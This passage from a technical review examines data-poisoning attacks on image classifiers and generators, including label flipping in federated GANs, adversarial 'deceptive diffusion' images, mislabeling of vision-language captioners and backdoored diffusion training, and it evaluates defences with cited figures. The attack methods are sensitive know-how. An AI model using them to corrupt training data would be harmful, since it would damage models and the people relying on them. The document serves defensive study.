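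The difference comes from which images each average is taken over. Mixing in the victim class makes some images more common in the output and others rarer. These relative changes cancel exactly when averaged over real images of the false label's class, because the probabilities in each distribution sum to one, and only the squared terms remain. They don't cancel when averaged over victim-class images, because most of those images become more common.

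For example, suppose every leaf picture is either clear or spotted, and 80% of healthy leaves are clear but only 20% of diseased ones are. Then $\chi^2$ is 2.25, and the exact divergences are as follows.

| Diseased leaves among those requested as "healthy" | Fall in divergence from diseased leaves | Divergence from real healthy leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.104 | 0.003 |
| 10% | 0.194 | 0.010 |
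| 20% | 0.343 | 0.036 |

Each doubling of $\beta$ nearly doubles the damage and nearly quadruples the deviation.

The result depends on the two classes overlapping, which the proof assumes. If no diseased leaf could pass for a healthy one, the deviation would be $-\ln(1-\beta)$, or 0.05, 0.11 and 0.22 in the three rows, which is nearly linear in $\beta$. So the attack is well hidden only between classes that look alike. Even then, the quadratic growth is a property of one statistic. A person who could recognise the disease and looked through the "healthy" pictures would find that a share $\beta$ of them were mislabelled.

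### Measurements on digits, cats and dogs

Shah and Ghosh tested the attack with 50 clients on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters divided by writer. The malicious clients labelled 3s as 8s on MNIST, cats as dogs on CIFAR-10, and 3s as 2s on FEMNIST. The server used no defence. The divergences in the table use fivefold weighting and were estimated from the patterns of edges in the images.

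| Dataset | From victim class, $\beta$ = 0 | 50% | 83% | From false label's class, $\beta$ = 0 | 50% | 83% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 221 | 190 | 109 | 0.4 | 38 | 80 |
| MNIST | 118 | 103 | 60 | 0.2 | 19 | 43 |
| CIFAR-10 | 305 | 269 | 169 | 0.5 | 55 | 110 |

The measurements move in the predicted direction, but their curves don't have the predicted shape. The divergence from the victim class falls at a constant rate in the approximation and fastest at the start in the exact mixture, but on FEMNIST it fell by 31 as $\beta$ rose to 50% and by another 81 between 50% and 83%. If the deviation were quadratic in $\beta$, it would have roughly quadrupled between 33% and 67%, but it rose only from 33 to 41.

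Settings with the same $\beta$ should also give the same result, but they did not at 50% on FEMNIST. The deviation was 38 when ten clients used fivefold weighting and 82 when all 50 clients flipped labels without the weighting. These figures contradict Shah and Ghosh's description of the two kinds of attack as numerically similar at equal $\beta$. Averaging separately trained models may again behave differently from pooling their data.

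The three datasets also agree more closely than expected. In all 20 settings with malicious clients, the deviation on CIFAR-10 was between 1.36 and 1.47 times the deviation on FEMNIST, even where the curves jumped up and down. Random fluctuations should differ between datasets, so the results are weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be.

FID gives a more practical picture of how visible the attack is.

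| Dataset | All classes, $\beta$ = 0 | All classes, 83% | False label only, $\beta$ = 0 | False label only, 33% | False label only, 83% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 28.4 | 30.1 | 31.7 | 47.2 | 89.4 |
| MNIST | 9.1 | 10.0 | 10.3 | 18.6 | 39.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.6 | 56.0 | 58.4 | 84.1 | 149.2 |

A developer who computed one FID for the whole generator would probably miss the attack. But the FID of the false label's images had already risen by 44% to 81% with only five malicious clients, and it rose almost linearly until $\beta$ reached 67%. A defender with trusted images of every class could compute a separate FID for each label, which takes only ten FIDs on a ten-class dataset. Shah and Ghosh argue that a defender wouldn't know which of the many pairs of classes to watch, but this check doesn't require knowing the pair.

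### What a classifier would learn from the output

Shah and Ghosh did not train a classifier on the generator's images, so the damage to a classifier has to be estimated. Suppose a developer requests 1,000 images of every class when $\beta$ is 50%. Requests for the victim class should still return correct images if enough clients are honest. The training set would then contain 1,000 victim-class images with the right label and 500 with the false one.

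False labels make up a third of the class, so the flipping condition is not met, and an ideal classifier would lose no accuracy. Because $\beta$ is always below one, the condition can be met in this set-up only if the wrong pictures are concentrated in part of the class. Real networks do lose accuracy, as Tolpegin and colleagues found with a similar share of false labels.

A developer who generates images of only one class is more exposed. If a grower has 400 real photographs of diseased leaves and requests 1,000 images of healthy leaves from the same generator, about 500 of the new images will show diseased leaves labelled "healthy". These outnumber the 400 correctly labelled photographs of diseased leaves.

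Some evidence comes from backdoor research, where the mislabelled pictures also carry a trigger. Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, added a small pattern to pictures from nine classes, labelled them "garbage truck" and trained a diffusion model on the result. With a poison rate of 10%, roughly half the training pictures labelled "garbage truck" showed something else, as did about 54% of the pictures the model generated for that label. So the mixture argument seems to hold for diffusion models too.

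Pan and colleagues then trained classifiers on generated images, at poison rates of 1% to 5%. These classifiers were 93.6% to 96.9% accurate on ordinary test pictures, compared with about 99.3% for classifiers trained on the poisoned originals. Part of that gap may come simply from training on synthetic images. In one of Aiken and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, when the generator was asked for one class, 28.5% of its pictures showed another class with a magenta square, but a classifier trained on the generator's output lost only 1.4 percentage points of overall accuracy.

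These results may understate the harm from unmarked pictures. A network can link the false label to the pattern or the square and still classify ordinary images correctly. If a mislabelled picture of a blighted leaf has no mark, the network can only link the label to the leaf itself.

### Deceptive Diffusion: right label, misread picture

A corrupted generator can also make images that match the request but that a classifier misclassifies. In *Deceptive Diffusion*, Beerens, Higham and Higham (2024) started with adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly so that a particular classifier misclassifies them. They managed to alter 51,918 of the 60,000 MNIST training digits this way, kept the original labels, and trained a diffusion model on the altered set.

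They then requested 100 pictures of each digit and showed them to the classifier, which recognised 99% of ordinary test digits. It misread 93.6% of the generated ones, including every 9. When the diffusion model had trained on unaltered digits, the classifier misread only 0.5% of its pictures. The classifier also made much the same confusions between digits on the new pictures as on the altered training images, although the diffusion model had received no information about those confusions.

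An attacker would rarely control the whole training set, so Beerens and colleagues trained further models on sets with 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the digits altered. The classifier's accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the share altered. This fits the mixture argument, since a generator that copies its training data will reproduce altered and unaltered digits in about their original proportions.

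The labels on these pictures look correct to a person. The total change to each training digit was no larger than changing every pixel by about 7% of the brightness range, so an altered 3 still looks like a 3. The diffusion model learned to draw 3s with similar alterations. Beerens and colleagues provide sample pictures as evidence that the labels look correct, which is weaker evidence than a test with volunteers like the one Souri and colleagues ran.

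A developer who trains a new classifier on these pictures, with the requested digit as the label, therefore adds no false labels. Training on correctly labelled adversarial examples is a common way to make classifiers harder to fool, and Beerens and colleagues suggest using their generator to produce such examples.

Harm is still possible. Beerens and colleagues mention earlier work in which adversarial examples were effective poison. A picture of a 3 that has been altered so that the old classifier reads it as an 8 probably contains faint patterns that networks associate with 8s. A new network that trains on it under the label "3" may learn to associate those patterns with 3s, and then misread ordinary 8s. This seems most likely when altered pictures make up most of the training set, because many ordinary 8s would teach the network to associate the patterns with 8s.

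Beerens and colleagues tested neither possibility, because they did not train a classifier on the output. They also leave open whether their pictures would fool classifiers other than the one they attacked. The proportional result describes how an existing classifier labels the generator's pictures, and gives little indication of how much accuracy a future classifier trained on them would lose.

The pictures are more clearly dangerous if the developer uses the attacked classifier to check or replace labels. The classifier might mistake a good picture of a 3 for an 8, then discard the picture or replace its correct label with "8". With the corrupted GAN of Shah and Ghosh, by contrast, the requested label is sometimes wrong, and a classifier trained on trusted data could correct it.

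### Misleading an automatic captioner

An attacker who posts pictures online may be able to alter them so that a program that labels scraped pictures will mislabel them. A false caption alone would not work, because the program would overwrite it, as human labellers would.

Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, tested this on vision-language models, which describe images in words. Developers of text-to-image models use them to caption millions of training images. Wu and colleagues examined 13 popular text-to-image models and found that all eight released since DALL-E 3 in 2023 with documented training data had used such captions.

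The attack changes a picture in ways a person would hardly notice, so that the captioner describes something else, such as a cat instead of a statue. Wu and colleagues counted a success only if the caption named the intended subject, left out the real one, and matched a picture of the intended subject better. With full access to three open captioners, they succeeded with 71% to 73% of pictures from one collection and 89% to 93% from another.

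A stronger version of the attack, run without access to the captioners' internals, fooled Microsoft's commercial captioner with 42% of pictures and Google's with 45%. The abstract's figure of "over 73%" for commercial systems is the failure rate of a text-to-image model that Wu and colleagues fine-tuned using only pictures that had already fooled a captioner, with their false captions. The model failed to draw an affected subject on request 82% of the time with Microsoft's captions and 73% with Google's. An untampered model failed about 9% of the time.

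In their main experiments, 125 altered pictures per subject caused a failure rate of 95%. Each subject's altered pictures made up 1% of the 12,500 training pictures, but they attacked 25 subjects at once, so a quarter of the training set was poisoned. With 25 altered pictures per subject, the failure rate was still 58%.

Most of the damage came from the false captions. When Wu and colleagues put equally false captions on unaltered pictures, the same model's failure rate was 85%. For two larger models, the failure rates with altered and unaltered pictures differed by at most one percentage point.

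### What carries over to classifiers

Wu and colleagues' first step applies directly to classifiers, although they did not train one. A developer who takes class labels from an automatic captioner would label the altered statue "cat". The attacker would have chosen both the picture and its label without access to the developer's dataset. Wu and colleagues altered existing pictures, but the method should work just as well on synthetic ones.

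The high failure rates of the text-to-image models don't carry over to classifiers, because generators and classifiers depend on different ratios. Suppose a collection has 1,000 correctly labelled cats and 10,000 correctly labelled statues, and an attacker adds 1,000 statues that the captioner labels "cat". Half the pictures labelled "cat" are now statues, so a generator would draw a statue for about half of all requests for a cat. But only 9% of the statues are labelled "cat", so an ideal classifier would still label a statue correctly. A generator is easiest to attack when the class named by the false label (here, cats) is rare, whereas a classifier is easiest to attack when the victim class (here, statues) is rare.

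The alterations might also weaken the attack on a classifier. They make the captioner's internal representation of a statue resemble its representation of a cat, and many classifiers start from the same kind of pretrained image network as these captioners. Such a classifier may already represent the altered statue as a cat, in which case training on it with the label "cat" would not change how the classifier labels ordinary statues. A classifier trained from scratch would be more likely to represent the image as a statue and learn the false label. Training both kinds of classifier on altered statues and measuring their recall on unaltered ones could test this.

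Wu and colleagues picked pairs at random from the 100 most common subjects in each collection, such as cats and statues. Many classifiers have to separate much more similar classes, such as two diseases of the same leaf. The captioner may confuse these under a weaker attack, or with no attack at all. Labelling programs that choose from a fixed list of classes could also behave differently from captioners that write free descriptions.

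Such pictures could reach a classifier's training set even if nobody meant to attack it. Wu and colleagues have released their code and plan a tool that artists could use to discourage companies from training on their work without permission. A developer who scrapes pictures from the web and labels them automatically might collect these protected images. Wu and colleagues also reported the weakness to Google and Microsoft, and Microsoft replied that it had no security impact.

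## Finding mislabelled fakes and limiting their effect

A developer with access to the training images can test whether a generator made each image and whether its label is right. In federated learning, the server can run neither test because it receives only the clients' updates.

As generators improve, their images become harder to detect as synthetic because they contain fewer of the traces that detectors rely on. Realism doesn't hide a false label, though, and a clear picture can make one easier to spot. An attacker can't easily avoid this, because fakes change how a classifier treats real blighted leaves only if the network represents them much like those leaves. A classifier trained on trusted images should therefore recognise the most harmful fakes.

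### Is the image synthetic?

Recent detectors do well on average with generators they were not trained on, but fail almost completely on a few. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*, presented a detector called FOX. Of the 360,000 synthetic images in its training data, 98% came from one Google model. They tested FOX and several older detectors on 33 other generators and five collections of real photographs, always with the same cut-off score. The table gives the accuracy of three of the detectors.

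| Generator | FOX | B-Free | DeFake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 99.7% | 98.9% | 80.5% |
| Midjourney v7 | 79.2% | 77.0% | 74.4% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 76.3% | 72.1% | 75.3% |
| Adobe Firefly | 58.7% | 98.6% | 76.4% |
| FLUX.2 Klein | 53.8% | 51.2% | 78.4% |
| Average of all 33 | 89.7% | 87.1% | 76.5% |

FOX's near-perfect results on easy generators show that it recognised almost all the real photographs. Its poor results on the last two generators must therefore come from missing fakes, about nine in ten Klein images and four in five Firefly images. FOX usually scored Firefly images higher than real photographs, but most still fell below the cut-off. A defender could correct the cut-off using sample Firefly images, but only if they knew the attacker had used Firefly.

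Detector accuracy varies just as widely in other recent results. *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that most existing detectors were 46% to 75% accurate on images collected in the wild, while its own method reached 95% to 98%. *SciFigDetect* (2026) tested detectors on scientific figures. One detector, trained on figures from a single generator, was 97.6% accurate on that generator's figures and 28.4% accurate on another's. When the training data included figures from both generators, its average accuracy was 95.6%.

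If an attacker trains a new GAN on a few hundred leaf images or scans, the detector will not have been trained on that GAN's output. Giakoumoglou and colleagues mostly tested large models that generate everyday pictures, so their results may not apply to such a GAN.

Correctly detecting that an image is synthetic doesn't prove an attack. The test would flag most of the extra pictures that developers generate for a rare class, whether or not the labels were right. If the developers used a corrupted generator like the one Shah and Ghosh studied, the test could not separate the mislabelled images from the rest, because all of them would be synthetic. It would also fail to flag real photographs with false labels.

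### Screening a class with a GAN discriminator

A developer concerned about one class could train a screener for it. Smutny (2025) tried this on MNIST by training a separate GAN for each digit, on 1,000 clean images of that digit, and keeping only the discriminator. The discriminator then scored new images labelled as that digit, and those with low scores were marked for a person to review.

To test for wrong labels, Smutny gave each discriminator 500 images of its own digit and 4,500 of the other nine digits, all labelled as its own digit. The discriminator for 0 clearly scored 0s higher than everything else. Most of the others separated their digit less cleanly. The discriminator for 4 failed, because it scored 1s and 9s higher than real 4s and would have let them through. Smutny reports score distributions but not detection rates.

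The failure is understandable because the discriminator for 4 learned to distinguish real 4s from its generator's attempts, and its training included no real 9s. An ordinary classifier trained on clean images of all ten digits would have learned the difference between 4s and 9s. Smutny's method also needs clean images, so a comparison with such a classifier would have been useful.

In another test, Smutny added perturbations to correctly labelled digits, as in a clean-label attack. Each discriminator scored 1,000 altered and 1,000 unaltered images, and Smutny set the threshold at the average score of a separate clean set. The discriminators detected every altered image once the perturbation strength reached 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the digit. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as is common, a person would probably have noticed changes of that size.

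The threshold also causes many false alarms. If scores are spread evenly around their average, half of all clean images fall below it. Smutny reports a steady number of false alarms and considers them easy to handle, because a person can review or discard the flagged images. But discarding half of a class would remove many of its less typical examples, which a classifier also needs to learn from.

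All the mislabelled images were real digits, so the results don't show how well the method would find synthetic poison. It might find synthetic images more easily than real ones, since the discriminator was trained to reject generated images, though only those from its own generator. Healthy and blighted leaves could also be as hard to separate as 4s and 9s.

### Finding labels that look wrong

Some methods look for label errors without any clean images. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) describes confident learning, one of the most prominent of these methods. The developer usually splits the data into parts, trains a classifier on all but one of them, and uses it to predict the labels of the remaining part. After repeating this for every part, the developer flags images that the classifier confidently assigned to a class other than their label.

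This procedure can miss mislabelled fakes because the parts used for training contain other fakes from the same generator, with the same false label. If these outnumber the real images in their neighbourhood, an ideal classifier will predict "healthy" for the held-out fakes too, and the method will flag none of them. It might even flag the real blighted leaves, whose labels are correct. The check therefore fails under the flipping condition, which is also when the attack succeeds. It should still work against smaller amounts of poison, which can harm real networks.

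A model trained on other data is less exposed to the poison in the suspect dataset. CLIP, which was trained on pictures and their captions, can measure how well a picture matches a phrase such as "a healthy vine leaf". The method DeFT uses CLIP with phrases that it adapts to each class, while LEMoN compares each image and its label with similar pairs. Both methods also use the suspect dataset, so the poison could still influence them.

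*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called SEI and compares it with these methods. After each pass through the training data, SEI measures how uncertain the classifier is about an image. It counts this uncertainty as positive if the prediction matches the label and negative if it doesn't, then adds up the values from all passes. A strongly negative total suggests a wrong label.

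The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of wrong labels found with the share of flags that were right. For the medical images, Li and colleagues added label errors based on the mistakes of a trained classifier. CIFAR-100N contains everyday pictures, and human annotators got about two fifths of its labels wrong. The last row, calculated for comparison, is the score for flagging every image.

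| Method | Skin lesions, 10% wrong | Skin lesions, 50% wrong | Prostate tissue, 10% wrong | Prostate tissue, 50% wrong | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident learning | 38% | 43% | 52% | 72% | 68% |
| DeFT | 15% | 34% | 41% | 70% | 75% |
| LEMoN | 31% | 67% | 56% | 75% | 78% |
| SEI | 48% | 80% | 73% | 82% | 81% |
| Flag every image | 18% | 67% | 18% | 67% | 57% |

SEI did best throughout, but it scored only 48% on skin lesions when a tenth of the labels were wrong. In that case, DeFT did worse than flagging every image. The two CLIP-based methods did much better on everyday pictures, perhaps because CLIP represents skin lesions poorly. An attacker's poison often makes up less than 10% of the training set, so the columns with few wrong labels are more relevant.

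Confident learning can work very well on easy images. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), 92% to 97% of the CIFAR-10 labels it flagged were in fact wrong, compared with 46% to 80% for photographs of food. It performed poorly on naturally occurring errors in scanned documents. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes a review of 40,000 pages that found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8% of them. With its default settings, confident learning found less than a quarter of the wrong labels.

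All of these wrong labels were on real images. Convincing fakes with wrong labels might be easier to find than natural errors, which often involve images that are hard for anyone to classify. But natural errors are rarely as consistent as an attacker's labels, and that consistency could make the fakes harder to find.

### How many flagged images are poison?

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when poison is rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 training images are poison, and a test catches 90% of the poison but also flags 5% of the clean images. It flags 90 of the 100 poison images and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only 15% of the flagged images are poison. If a test using Smutny's threshold caught all the poison but flagged half the clean images, only 2% of the flagged images would be poison.

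A 15% hit rate would be a poor basis for accusing a data supplier, but a reviewer would need to check only 585 images instead of 10,000. The developer could also delete all 585, which would cut the poison to about 0.1% of the remaining set but also remove 5% of the clean images. Some classes might lose more than others. On prostate tissue images with half the labels wrong, SEI flagged 14% of correctly labelled images in one class and 26% in another.

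A developer could also flag only images that a detector classifies as synthetic and that also fail the label check. If each test had the same error rates as above and their errors were independent, the pair would flag 81 poison images and about 25 clean ones, so 77% of flagged images would be poison. The combination would spare most correctly labelled synthetic images. But it would miss real photographs with false labels, and fakes from generators that the detector didn't recognise.

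### Judging clients without their images

In federated learning, the server has to assess clients from their updates and anything else they report. Robust aggregation barely reduced the damage in the vine-leaf attack. The model-consistency defence checks for updates that vary too little, which indicates GAN images more than false labels. Some newer defences are designed specifically to counter label flipping.

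Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *AntiFLipper*, ask each client to run the current shared model on its own images before training. The client reports how many images of each class it has and how many of them the model got right. A malicious client that has labelled blighted leaves "healthy" will tend to report low accuracy, because the model still recognises the blight. An honest client may also report low accuracy if it holds many images of a difficult class, so the server corrects for this:

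$$r_j = a_j - \sum_k \pi_{jk} \hat{A}_k$$

Here $a_j$ is the accuracy that client $j$ reports, $\pi_{jk}$ is the share of its images labelled as class $k$, and $\hat{A}_k$ is the model's accuracy on that class, estimated from all the clients' reports. For example, if the model correctly classifies 90% of healthy leaves and 70% of blighted ones, a client with four blighted leaves for every healthy one should report about 74%. The server treats the client as suspect if it reports much less.

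The server also compares the direction of each client's change to the last layer with that of the median change. It reduces the weight of suspicious clients and excludes them after repeated warnings.

In the tests, malicious clients swapped the labels of five pairs of classes on all their images. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, eight of them malicious, over three runs. In the rows marked "false", the malicious clients hid the attack by evaluating the model on their original labels.

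| Spread of data | Malicious clients' reports | Accuracy, plain average | Accuracy, AntiFLipper | Attackers excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | honest | 42.1% | 73.3% | 24 of 24 |
| Moderately uneven | honest | 44.2% | 72.0% | 24 of 24 |
| Moderately uneven | false | 44.2% | 72.0% | 24 of 24 |
| Very uneven | honest | 43.8% | 49.1% | 23 of 24 |
| Very uneven | false | 43.8% | 43.1% | 1 of 24 |

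The accuracy figures from Rahman and colleagues are also the average recall of the victim classes, because every class was a victim class and all ten are equally common in the CIFAR-10 test set. Rahman and colleagues don't report recall for individual classes.

AntiFLipper adds little overhead. Each report takes 84 bytes, the extra evaluation adds about 7% to a client's training time, and the server's work takes about as long as plain averaging. Its main weakness, shown in the last row, arises when data is very uneven, because a few clients may then hold most of a class. If those clients are malicious, their own reports determine the accuracy the server expects of them.

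*GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) uses only the clients' updates. In the first few rounds, the server learns how similar the honest clients' last-layer changes usually are. It later rejects clients whose similarity score is far from that norm. The method assumes that no attacker takes part in those first rounds, but the vine-leaf attack could start in the first round.

Sameera and colleagues ran tests with 50 clients whose data was unevenly spread. Malicious clients relabelled their images of one class as another. The table gives recall on the victim class when 25% of clients were malicious. The alternative defences were Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and FLAME.

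| Attack-free rounds | Fashion-MNIST, best alternative | Fashion-MNIST, GShield | EMNIST digits, best alternative | EMNIST digits, GShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88.8% | 92.3% | 87.3% | 97.9% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 90.2% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
| 15 | 93.7% | 94.0% | 86.9% | 88.4% |

GShield did best in every row, but its lead shrank as the attack-free period grew longer. This is surprising, because more clean rounds should give it a better picture of honest behaviour. The abstract reports that GShield improved accuracy on the victim class by 43% to 65%, a range that matches one test on network traffic records. In the image tests, its largest lead over the best alternative was about 11 points. On Fashion-MNIST, GShield took 0.36 seconds per round, compared with 1.86 for FLAME and 0.02 for the median.

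Neither team tested synthetic poison, and neither did Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif (2025), who also tested flipped labels by relabelling real images. Their *FedNIA* feeds random noise through each client's model and looks for unusual activity inside the network.

AntiFLipper might well detect a client that added blighted fakes labelled "healthy", since the shared model would at first classify those fakes as blighted. But the client could leave the fakes out of its report. If the attack succeeded, the model would start to classify the fakes as healthy, and even a report that included them would look normal. An attack on one class also changes the last layer less than swapping the labels of all ten classes does, which could make it harder to detect.

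In the test by Rahman and colleagues that most resembled the vine-leaf attack, malicious clients relabelled only a quarter of their images in each round. AntiFLipper still detected every attacker, but the final model was slightly less accurate than with plain averaging (72.1% against 73.6%). The attack did little harm, and excluding the malicious clients also removed their correctly labelled images.

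### Checking recall class by class

The evidence best supports a simpler measure, which is to test the classifier for damage instead of searching for the poisoned images. The defender collects correctly labelled images of every class from a trusted source, measures the classifier's recall on each class, and compares the results with those of an earlier or clean model. This works for real and synthetic poison, however realistic the fakes are, and doesn't require access to the training images. It also reveals damage that may not show in overall accuracy, as happened when Tolpegin and colleagues' classifier stopped recognising dogs.

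The test set does not need to be large. With 100 images per class, a measured recall of 95% has a standard error of about two points. A loss as large as the one on leaf blight would be obvious even with 20 images. A loss of six points, like the one pGAN caused on 3s, would be close to the smallest loss detectable with 100 images. If each of ten classes has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40%, so the defender should test more images of a suspicious class before acting.

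The classifier's errors also suggest which training images to review first. If it calls blighted leaves healthy, a developer with access to the training data can start with the images labelled "healthy". The trusted images should cover the different forms of each class, because an attack on one rare kind of lesion would barely change recall on the whole class. The check also won't reveal a backdoor, which causes errors only when a trigger is present, or an attack that targets a single picture.

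A server can also use trusted images during training. In each round, FLTrust trains a reference model on them and gives more weight to client updates that point in a similar direction. In the sketch experiment with three malicious clients, Perifanis and Pavlidis found that FLTrust cut the attack success rate from 12.6% to 0.8%, close to the background rate. It did less well in Rahman and colleagues' tests on moderately uneven CIFAR-10 data. With 100 trusted images, it reached 69.2% accuracy but gave no weight to 44% of the honest clients. Nguyen and colleagues advise that when a defence relies on a trusted set, the set should resemble the data the model will be used on.

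If no one is allowed to gather a trusted set in one place, the clients can measure class recall on their own images. AntiFLipper's reports already contain the necessary counts, though malicious clients can falsify them. If the server has trusted images, retraining on them may repair the model, as it did after the targeted attack on vine leaves. The server should hold some back from retraining so that it can then remeasure recall on images the model has not seen.
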